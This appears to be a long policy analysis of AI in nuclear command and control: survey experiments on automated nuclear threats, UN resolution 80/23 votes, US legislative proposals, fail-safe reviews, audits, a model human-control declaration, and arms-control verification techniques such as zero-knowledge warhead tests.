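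But a leader who wants to keep the power to launch may not want to keep it in every circumstance. A leader who expects to be dead within minutes has less reason to insist on deciding personally. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued publicly since 2019 that the United States needs a "dead hand" of its own. Even a leader who insists on making the final decision might still accept a warning system that leaves almost nothing to decide. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* calls assurances by governments helpful but "insufficient" and asks for binding legal measures.

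Another reason to doubt the argument is that a leader might find automation useful for making threats. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (August 2026) imagine Russia invading a NATO country and threatening nuclear war if the alliance intervenes. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. If Russia had handed the launch to a computer, the threat might be easier to believe, since fear of the consequences would not stop a computer. The usual comparison is with a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so can no longer swerve.

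### What the experiments found

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments run in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

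In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated one, the system was switched on. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should join the NATO attack anyway.

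The second survey repeated the first with milder wording. It left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might let someone override the computer. The third survey used the milder wording with members of Parliament. Because there were few of them, each MP read both versions, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
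|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking despite the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

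In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Overall support for defying Putin was still between 42% and 47%. Automating the threat had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia or on whether they wanted more military spending, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because they were less willing to fight when the threat was automated, yet did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of that estimate when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The August article leaves out this puzzle when it reports that automated threats were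 more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

The results show that automation could be tempting, but not that any leader would do it. The surveys measured how the targets of a threat might react, and most MPs would not take part in a real decision of this kind. The researchers conclude from the MPs' answers that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited", and stress that no state should do it.

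An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports that MPs found an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, significantly more credible and effective than an ambiguous one. This is evidence against keeping rivals guessing, at least for a state that wants to force others to back down. It applies less to a state that only wants to prevent an attack on itself.

The scenario also assumes away the problem of verification. Participants learned from trusted intelligence agencies that the machine was on, whereas Western governments took years to find out about Perimeter. A leader who wanted to benefit from an automated threat would have to convince the enemy that people had lost control, so a secret machine would not help. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest using a demonstration, a public announcement or a private message.

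The main danger may be a state that keeps its promise in peacetime, passes every inspection, and then switches on an automatic launch system in a crisis and announces it. The 1994 pledge could have been reversed in a similar way. To rule this out, inspectors would have to look for the ability to switch to automatic launch, which is much harder to find than a system already running.

### The one formal request for openness

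On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked nuclear states to be more open about human control. The request is in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico introduced the draft, dated 16 October.

In its first paragraph the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. That is broader than the Biden–Xi sentence. The request for openness comes in paragraph 2, which has three parts:

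- Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so should publish policies and doctrines that affirm human control and put it into operation.
- The policies should make clear that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
- States should voluntarily inform "relevant forums" about these measures and how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security".

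Paragraph 2 asks for a transparency measure, which is much less than verification. Its reference to implementation is the most useful part for someone checking a pledge, because a state that took it seriously might describe which steps in its launch chain require a person and how it tests them. But the Assembly set no deadline or format, did not say which forums it meant, and gave nobody the job of checking whether the answers were true. States could also leave out anything they considered sensitive.

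Even so, no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, which the Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea and Israel, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained.

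The table lists the reasons that five of the recognised powers and Pakistan give. Those for Russia, China and Pakistan come from the RSIS commentary.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Too little recognition of AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | Premature before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear states |
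| Pakistan | Abstained | Left out AI risks beyond NC3, and ignored differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose |

The three Western governments gave surprisingly little reason for not supporting the resolution. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, has three sentences on it, in which they said they could not support it, objected that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their 2022 pledge. The objection has some basis, because the only benefits the Assembly named were for disarmament, such as better verification, and it did not mention that AI might reduce false alarms. But this is a reason to amend the preamble. The governments did not explain what was wrong with publishing a doctrine or reporting on it voluntarily, although they said in the same statement that they believed in a "verifiable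 approach" to disarmament.

Britain's vote is the hardest to reconcile with its earlier position, because Britain had welcomed new reporting or verification mechanisms for military AI in general in its 2022 strategy. The United States might argue that it already publishes its policy, and that would be a fair argument on the first part of paragraph 2.

The separate votes hint at what bothered the opponents. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that the Assembly voted separately on only two paragraphs. One described the technical failings of AI, including hallucinations, and passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The other put the subject on the agenda for 2026 and passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on paragraph 2. Some governments may have disliked a continuing UN debate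 more than the request itself, or they may have seen no point in singling out a paragraph of a text they were going to reject anyway.

A second resolution adopted the same day, on military AI more generally, supports this reading for the United States. It passed by 167 to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that Washington had voted for a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology. Britain, France and China neither opposed the second resolution nor abstained on it, so they seem to object specifically to a UN discussion of nuclear command.

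Some supporters had reservations. Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote for human control was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". States without nuclear weapons also have practical reasons to want more openness. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, told a forum in New York in November 2026 that governments now have to follow the behaviour of complex technical systems as well as interpret each other's intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

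### What happened in 2026

Paragraph 4 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear what that session decided about it.

Governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June to discuss military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices. It came from the more general resolution, so it was not a response to the request in paragraph 2.

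On 4 December the countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a review conference at the UN with another call for human control of these weapons. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) puts their number at 75 and notes that the nuclear powers stayed away, so the governments that most want an answer again met without the states that could give one.

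### Which reasons would survive a technical solution?

If engineers could prove to a rival that no launch order can arise without a person, while revealing nothing else, and could detect any later change to the system, then secrecy and the ease of changing software would be weak excuses for refusing to check the launch-order claim. Such a proof would also solve part of the definition problem, because the engineers would have to decide what the claim meant before they could prove it. States would still need to agree politically on how much evidence is enough for the independent-evidence claim and how much time is enough for the refusal claim.

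Governments would still fear getting nothing in return, but that fear would matter less. In the earlier example, suppose that better methods reduce the harm of disclosure from 2 to 0.5. A government would still gain most by staying silent while its rival disclosed. But suppose there is also a benefit of 1 for being believed, perhaps because a reassured rival is less likely to put its own forces on alert. Disclosing alone would then leave the government 0.5 better off, rather than 1 worse off as it would with the original harm of 2, so it would have a reason to disclose even if its rival did not.

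Even if a check gave perfect proof, some states would still want to keep their enemies guessing, and for them perfect proof is worse than poor proof. Israel would have no more reason to accept a check than it has now. Bad relations would also remain an obstacle, since two governments would still have to negotiate the visits and decide what to do about a failed test.

Resolution 80/23 is the best evidence that political reasons alone are enough to keep states from offering a check. Paragraph 2 did not require inspections or source code and let states protect their secrets, yet six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution and the other three abstained. Some of them might have accepted a better text or a smaller forum, as Russia's explanation implies. But even if the technical problems were solved, probably none of them would offer a check unless its government also came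 to see some value in having its pledge believed.

The United States, Britain and France would find it hardest to keep refusing checks. They have promised the most, they already publish more than Russia or China, and their submarines make retaliation likely even without an automated launch system. China and Pakistan have a better case for caution while they fear that an enemy could destroy much of their forces in a first strike.

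## What a state could show on its own

A government could start to make its pledge credible without a partner, a treaty or a foreign inspector. It would have to publish more than it does now and let someone outside the chain of command check what it publishes. The table lists five possible steps, from least to most revealing.

| Step | What the government publishes | Who checks it | What stays secret | How it could become an empty form |
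|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine naming the functions closed to AI | The list of functions | Anyone can check the wording; only insiders can check the practice | Software, plans and codes | A definition of AI so narrow that nothing counts |
| Physical separation of AI warning tools from launch systems | The rule and the number of exceptions | Military safety engineers | Network maps | Temporary connections that become permanent |
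| Fail-safe review with a public summary | Reviewers' names, scope, number of recommendations adopted | An independent panel | The weaknesses it found | A friendly panel and a summary without criticism |
| Regular reports to the legislature | An unclassified report | Legislators and their cleared staff | A classified annex | The same text every year |
| Audit by cleared outsiders | A finding on each promise | Auditors who do not answer to the military | The evidence they examined | Auditors who see only what the military selects |

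### A doctrine that names functions

Most existing pledges state a principle. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise puts "meaningful human control" first among five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. A doctrine would be more useful if it also listed the tasks that AI may not do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion in which more than 60 people from government, industry and research sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups: research, monitoring (including early warning), decision support, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing forces. A government could mark each group as open to AI, limited or closed. Maintenance would be easy to leave open, because a wrong prediction about a worn part would not start a war. Directing forces, which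 includes launch authority, would be mostly closed.

In the American terminology that Shanahan set out in 2025, nuclear "decision-making" includes assessing the situation and consulting about it, as well as the choice itself. A doctrine that barred AI from decision-making would therefore rule out most of the tools that US commanders say they want. A clearer doctrine would name the acts it reserves for humans, such as choosing whether to launch, composing a launch order and authenticating it. It should bar all software from these acts, because a simple rule-based program could launch missiles just as well as a machine learning system.

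Such a list would reveal no code, network or weakness. It would also give a whistleblower or a journalist something definite to contradict.

### Bills that would bar AI from launching

Governments can rewrite a doctrine at will, as the Trump administration did when it dropped "all actions critical to" from the American pledge. A law is harder to change, but Section 1638 only states what national policy "should" be, and members of Congress have tried several times to add a prohibition.

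The 2023 bill against autonomous launch did not become law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a broader bill, the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons and for two other purposes (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting. Under its text, any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications is a "high-consequence" application of AI (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

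The Senate's draft of the annual defence act for fiscal 2027 contains the proposal that has gone furthest. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft on 10 June and based its AI sections largely on a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it leaves out the targeting ban. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. Slotkin had told NOTUS that this would be a sign of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

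The Arms Control Association calls the prohibition categorical. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the draft "essentially bans" AI from launching nuclear weapons or applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If the human-judgment condition also applied to nuclear launch, the Pentagon could argue that some AI involvement was legal. Even a categorical ban would cover only the launch decision, so it would have the same gaps as the Biden–Xi sentence.

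The bill then stalled in the Senate, which voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin debating it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put AI limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In early December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no compromise text. The ban therefore appears to be pending, and section 1638 remains the law.

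### Separation and firebreaks

Under a separation rule, computers that use AI to detect an attack would have no electronic connection to the computers that prepare and send launch orders. An officer would read the AI's assessment on a screen and, if the president gave an order, enter that order into a different machine. An error or an intruder in the warning software could then mislead people but could not produce a launch order directly.

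This would support the claim that no valid launch order can arise without a person. It would provide almost no support for the claim that decision-makers can see independent evidence, because an officer can pass a wrong conclusion from one machine to the other just as easily as a cable can.

A government could publish the rule without revealing how its systems are connected. Its own engineers would have to trace the connections, including those through maintenance laptops and shared networks, and repeat the work after each upgrade. The rule would mean little if officials granted exceptions for speed, or counted only the last computer in the chain as a "launch system". Publishing the number of exceptions each year would make that somewhat harder to hide.

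The way a tool is used also changes over time. A program that a command bought to sort satellite images could end up ranking threats for the president. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks" that would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a support tool is used for a more sensitive job. This might be the least burdensome useful rule on the list, since it adds paperwork only when someone wants to extend a tool's role.

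Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, uses the same word for something more technical. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants nuclear states to hold talks on automated firebreaks inside their command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also calls for:

- a formal commitment, ideally binding, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons
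- regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks
- independent audits of those practices
- a move away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation
- agreement that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack

A state could adopt most of these measures alone. The change of posture would probably support the refusal claim better than any report could, because a president who did not plan to launch before enemy warheads landed would have far more than a few minutes to question a warning.

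The association is also developing a longer list with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The network's *Firebreaks* describes the plan. Specialists in AI and nuclear operations will draft "a menu of specific, targeted, and actionable policies", and the partners will test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States. They will then ask experts on other countries' forces whether the proposals would work in those countries, because a rule designed for American silos and command centres may make little sense for a state with a few missile submarines. The project builds on the network's earlier recommendation that nuclear powers carry out fail-safe reviews.

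### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state looks for ways its nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War, when a committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, examined the American command system on behalf of the defence secretary.

In section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to arrange a new independent review, along the lines of Kirkpatrick's, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command system and the system that warns of attack. The mandate covered the risk that digital technology or a cyberattack could lead to unauthorised or mistaken use. That was broad enough to include AI, although Congress wrote it in 2021, before the first popular chatbots. It is unclear who carried out the review, how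 much of it the Pentagon has released and whether the reviewers looked at machine learning. A foreign government would need to know at least those three things before giving the review any weight.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which Isabelle Williams wrote in September 2026, calls for "a new generation" of reviews that cover AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. Williams wants them to be comprehensive, independent and periodic. Her case is that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews:

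- that systems behave largely as their designers intended
- that human judgement remains central to decisions
- that engineers can test a technology well enough before using it

Williams adds that AI, unlike earlier technologies, interacts across nuclear systems instead of working as separate hardware. Commercial firms develop most of it, and their engineers rarely understand nuclear operations, while nuclear officers rarely understand advanced AI.

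The argument about testing is the most persuasive, because a machine learning system may fail on an input that nobody thought to try. Williams has less evidence for how much nuclear forces already use AI. Her examples, from Ukraine and Iran, come from conventional wars. But this lack of evidence is also a reason to hold a review, since a government cannot manage tools that it has not listed.

A review could test AI with the risk assessment that the Federation of American Scientists proposed in an earlier memo. Testers would measure how often a model invents false information when given data similar to what it would process in service. They would watch operators work with it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system, for example by corrupting its training data, to see how the software and its users reacted.

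The second test would measure how often real warning officers accept a false alert, which public experiments cannot do. A government could publish the rate from a simulated exercise without describing the software. It might hesitate, because an enemy would learn how easily a false alarm could fool the officers.

Under the memo's proposal, Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains American warheads would write the framework, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. These bodies have the necessary knowledge, but the proposal's weak point is that Strategic Command would be assessing tools it wants to use. Outsiders would find the framework more convincing if an independent panel ran the tests.

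The public summary is the part of a review that could most easily become uninformative. A ministry can choose sympathetic reviewers, exclude the difficult systems and publish a short summary containing only praise. A summary that describes a fault engineers have already repaired is more believable than one that lists no faults.

### Reports to the legislature

American law already makes the Pentagon report on autonomous weapons, and Congress could extend the same system to nuclear command. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how this duty grew over three annual defence acts. The act for 2024 required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 added yearly reports, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approved and deployed. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days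 if it waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system and the expected duration, but secret details can go in an annex.

A nuclear version could state which functions use AI, what has changed since the last report and whether anyone has suspended a rule. It could go in the report that Congress already receives every two years on plans for nuclear weapons and their command system. The Senate's draft for 2027 would amend that report, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the same draft would set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI and autonomous systems. Records of near misses would be especially useful for judging warning software, because real false alarms are rare.

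A reporting duty can also miss the systems that matter most. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A nuclear warning tool that advised the president and a handful of officers could fall below the threshold.

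Another part of the 2026 act created a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI. Its report is due in January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own, and at the end of June there was no public sign that it had met. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the committee could "easily devolve into a box-checking exercise", but suggest that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could improve its chances. If so, the value of a report depends partly on legislators who are willing to press the ministry.

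### Auditors with clearances

A state would reveal the most by letting auditors from outside the armed forces examine the systems directly. The auditors would need security clearances, so the government would still decide who could see its secrets. But it could choose them jointly with the legislature, including the opposition, and let them publish a short finding on each promise without military approval of the wording.

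An audit team would need both nuclear officers and AI engineers, since neither group knows the other's field well. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the people and the software together in realistic conditions. It also recommends checking for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and "model drift", in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes. It warns that the government may need new arrangements for outsiders to work on classified or isolated systems.

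Budget cuts and political pressure could weaken an audit before it began. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's independent testing office would check autonomous systems, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who delayed a new warning tool to satisfy an auditor would go against the memo.

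Which systems are audited matters as much as who audits them. On 11 September, Shanahan returned to the concern that AI outside the nuclear systems will shape what commanders believe, and also warned of AI speeding up decisions and acting on people's behalf (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). Auditors could cover those outside systems by tracing each item of information that reaches the president in an exercise back to its source.

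### A model declaration

The paragraph below is one way to combine the five steps. A government could adapt it to its own forces.

> Only the head of government, or a human successor named in advance, may decide to use nuclear weapons. A launch order can become valid only after two people have each taken a physical step that no software can take for them. We do not use artificial intelligence, meaning software that has learned its behaviour from data, to write, authenticate or send launch orders. Computers that use artificial intelligence to warn of attack have no electronic connection to computers that send launch orders. Officers who assess a warning always see data from at least one sensor that artificial intelligence has not processed, and may report a false alarm without penalty. We will not suspend these rules in a crisis. Every two years, auditors from outside the armed forces will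 test these arrangements, and we will publish their names and their finding on each promise. We will tell the legislature of any exception within 30 days.

The draft sets no minimum time for a decision, because an attacker partly controls how much time there is. The next table shows who could confirm each phrase, assuming the legislature is independent and has staff with security clearances.

| Phrase | Legislature | Ally | Rival |
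|---|---|---|---|
| "a human successor named in advance" | In part: it can read the rule but cannot exclude a secret one | In part, if the government shares the rule | No |
| "two people have each taken a physical step" | Yes, through the auditors' tests | In part, at a demonstration | No |
| "do not use artificial intelligence" for launch orders | In part, from software inventories and contracts | In part, from briefings | No, though a leak could disprove it |
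| "no electronic connection" | Yes, at the sites auditors visit | Only if it shares the system | No |
| "data from at least one sensor" | Yes, from exercise records | In part, if it operates a sensor | No |
| "without penalty" | In part, from personnel files and officers' testimony | No | No |
| "will not suspend these rules in a crisis" | Not in advance | Not in advance | Not in advance |
| "publish their names and their finding" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
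| "tell the legislature of any exception" | In part: it sees only the notices it receives | Only if they are public | Only if they are public |

How much an ally can confirm depends on what it shares with the government making the pledge. Britain, for example, hosts an early-warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire that supplies data to the United States, so it knows more about one American sensor than most allies do. A rival can confirm only that the government published what it said it would.

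### Does self-review reassure only friends?

The obvious objection to all of this is that a state's report on itself convinces only people who already trust it. A simple calculation with invented numbers suggests that the problem is slightly different. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is keeping its pledge. A state that keeps it would publish a clean review 95% of the time. A state that breaks it, and picks its own reviewers, would manage the same 90% of the time. After reading a clean review, the rival should put the chance at

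0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%.

An ally that began 90% confident that the state was keeping its pledge would end at about 90.5%. The review is weak evidence for allies too, because a cheating state could have produced it so easily. If independent auditors would let a cheating state through only 30% of the time, passing their audit would raise the rival's estimate from 50% to 76%. A result is stronger evidence when a dishonest government would find it harder to get, so the choice of auditors and their freedom to publish bad news matter more than the length of the report.

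The rival still has to believe that the auditors are independent, so the objection still largely holds. Beijing might give an American audit some credit because the parties in Congress are rivals and the press publishes leaks. China and Russia have no legislature or press that could provide a similar check, so the same steps would earn them less trust even if done honestly. They would have reason to think that a contest in self-reporting was designed to favor Western governments.

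Self-review can also make other countries safer, whether or not they believe the summary. If a fail-safe review leads a state to repair a fault that could have caused a mistaken launch, the country that would have been hit is safer. The United States could therefore want Russia to review its own systems even if it never saw the results. But to be confident that a person must act before a Russian launch order becomes valid, the United States would need more than a statement Russian officials could write themselves.

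## Technical checks that could protect secrets

A rival that distrusts a government's auditors would want to send its own inspectors. They would need to confirm that no launch order can arise without positive human action, ideally without learning anything else. They could probably do this with existing methods for one device in one room, but they could not do it for a whole command system, because the host might own a device it never disclosed.

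No state is known to have let a rival use any of these methods on its NC3. The table shows how far each has progressed elsewhere.

| Method | Where people have used or tested it |
|---|---|
| Counting objects under covers | Real missiles, under New START |
| Neutron detector with an agreed threshold | Real missiles, under the 1987 treaty; also part of New START's rules |
| Information barrier for warheads | Prototypes |
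| Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads | Laboratory tests on metal cubes and uranium |
| Cryptographic commitment and hardware attestation | Ordinary commercial computing |
| One-way data link | Industrial and government networks |
| Mathematical proof about a program | An operating system kernel and 123 software libraries |

### Counting warheads without seeing them

New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile even though covers hid the warheads' design. This is managed access, in which the host covers or withholds sensitive items but lets inspectors confirm an agreed fact. Here the fact was the number of warheads on each missile, which each country declared and inspectors checked. Under the earlier START I treaty, inspectors had only confirmed that a missile did not carry more than the maximum number of warheads for its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists'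 *Verification of New START* (2010).

For a missile in a silo, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors named a base. Within an hour, the host had to stop moving missiles and opening silo doors there.
2. The inspectors picked a silo and used a satellite receiver to compare its position with the declared coordinates.
3. They watched the silo opening, normally from within 50 metres, and kept the missile's front section or the vehicle carrying it in sight.
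4. The host covered the warheads, out of view if it preferred. Inspectors could look inside the vehicles and structures involved to make sure that they held no other warheads.
5. The inspectors counted the covered shapes. The covers could hide a warhead's design but could not get in the way of the count.

If the host said that one of the objects was not a warhead, it could prove this with a neutron detector. The two sides measured the natural background, then added four times its square root to set a threshold. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold would be 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. An object that gave 140 counts or fewer was not nuclear, and the inspectors learned almost nothing else about it.

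Inspectors used neutrons in a similar way under the 1987 treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to tell them apart (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Even a cover could cause years of technical argument, presumably because each side worried that a cover fitted differently could hide an extra warhead. Under START I, Russia agreed to extra measurements and seals to show that the cover on an SS-25 missile sat exactly as it had in a demonstration, according to a text published by the US Department of Defense. The United States demonstrated a measuring device for the same purpose at its Trident submarine base in Georgia in February 2005.

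Counting warheads under covers worked partly because neither side had a reason to display fakes, since a dummy warhead would have counted against the host's own limit. A pledge of human control reverses this incentive, because a host that wanted to cheat would show inspectors a compliant device and use a different one in practice.

### Information barriers

Counting was enough to verify New START, but inspectors under a treaty on dismantling warheads would need to confirm that an object is a real warhead. The measurements that could show this would also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret but shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light.

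The barrier can test a warhead for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare it with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency took the attribute approach in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. Its weakness is that the host knows exactly what a fake has to achieve. Template comparison is harder to fool, but the machine has to record much more sensitive data. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, compares the two methods.

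The host also needs to be sure that the machine does not leak secrets, and the inspector needs to be sure that its green light comes from a real measurement. Neither can easily check a modern chip. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that such equipment would probably contain circuits with millions of components, each about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are bigger.

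Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, built a barrier with no digital parts, so it runs no software. It has about 500 components, each around a centimetre in size, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The barrier counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows after each pulse, discards the rest, and shows the total on a row of lights. In a test, it distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead part, from plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

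This approach leaves some hard problems open. Someone could still swap a component in the factory or during shipping, and the approach does not yet include a way to certify the detector, the cables or the neutron source. Even so, an inspector can take apart 500 common components much more easily than a microchip, and this applies to launch equipment too.

### The zero-knowledge warhead test

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists invented the idea for mathematical statements, and Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapted it to physical objects. In their example, Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number without telling him the number.

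Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If every pair matches, the last one probably does too. Alice then empties one of her two bags into one remaining bucket and the second bag into the other, and Bob counts the totals. Suppose each bag held 30 marbles and each bucket 412. Bob finds 442 in both, so he knows the bags matched, but he cannot work out the 30 because he never learned the 412. If Alice had prepared one uneven pair to disguise uneven bags, it would have escaped Bob's count only one time in ten.

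For a warhead, neutrons take the place of marbles. The inspector would have full access to the final readings, so there would be much less need for an information barrier. The full version appeared in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), but its results were calculations. The first physical test came in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016). It used detectors in which passing neutrons create visible bubbles, with no electronics inside. The inspection would work like this:

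1. In private, the host measures how many neutrons pass through a warhead at each detector position.
2. The host preloads sets of detectors with the "complement" of that picture, so that dense parts of the warhead get more bubbles in advance and thin parts get fewer.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the warhead under test.
4. Both warheads receive the same agreed dose of neutrons.
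5. The two sides count the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector should show the same total, apart from random noise.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 bubbles. At a position where a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, the host preloads 500. Where it lets through enough for 900, the host preloads 300. The inspector sees about 1,200 at both positions, as expected beforehand, and so learns nothing about the design. If a fake let through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles at the first position, the total would be about 1,300. Random variation would usually be around 35 (the square root of 1,200), so a gap of 100 would be suspicious.

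Philippe and colleagues used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warhead parts. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and used seven detectors, with a total of 1,191 bubbles in each. The matching object gave a flat result, as it should. They then tried four fakes. Those with the pattern swapped from left to right, a steel cube added or a steel cube removed were all obvious. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to detect, because a genuine object would differ from the expected result by that much about 1.3% of the time. The researchers recommend a stricter threshold or repeated tests for differences that small.

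They also calculate how often a host could cheat undetected. Suppose there are ten objects, only the reference is genuine, and the host has preloaded nine detector sets to suit the nine fakes. The inspector's random choice assigns the one honest set to the genuine object with probability 1/10. Otherwise the sets don't match the objects, and the test misses the mismatch, say, 10% of the time. The host then escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second independent round would cut this to about 4%. With only one reference and one test object, Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

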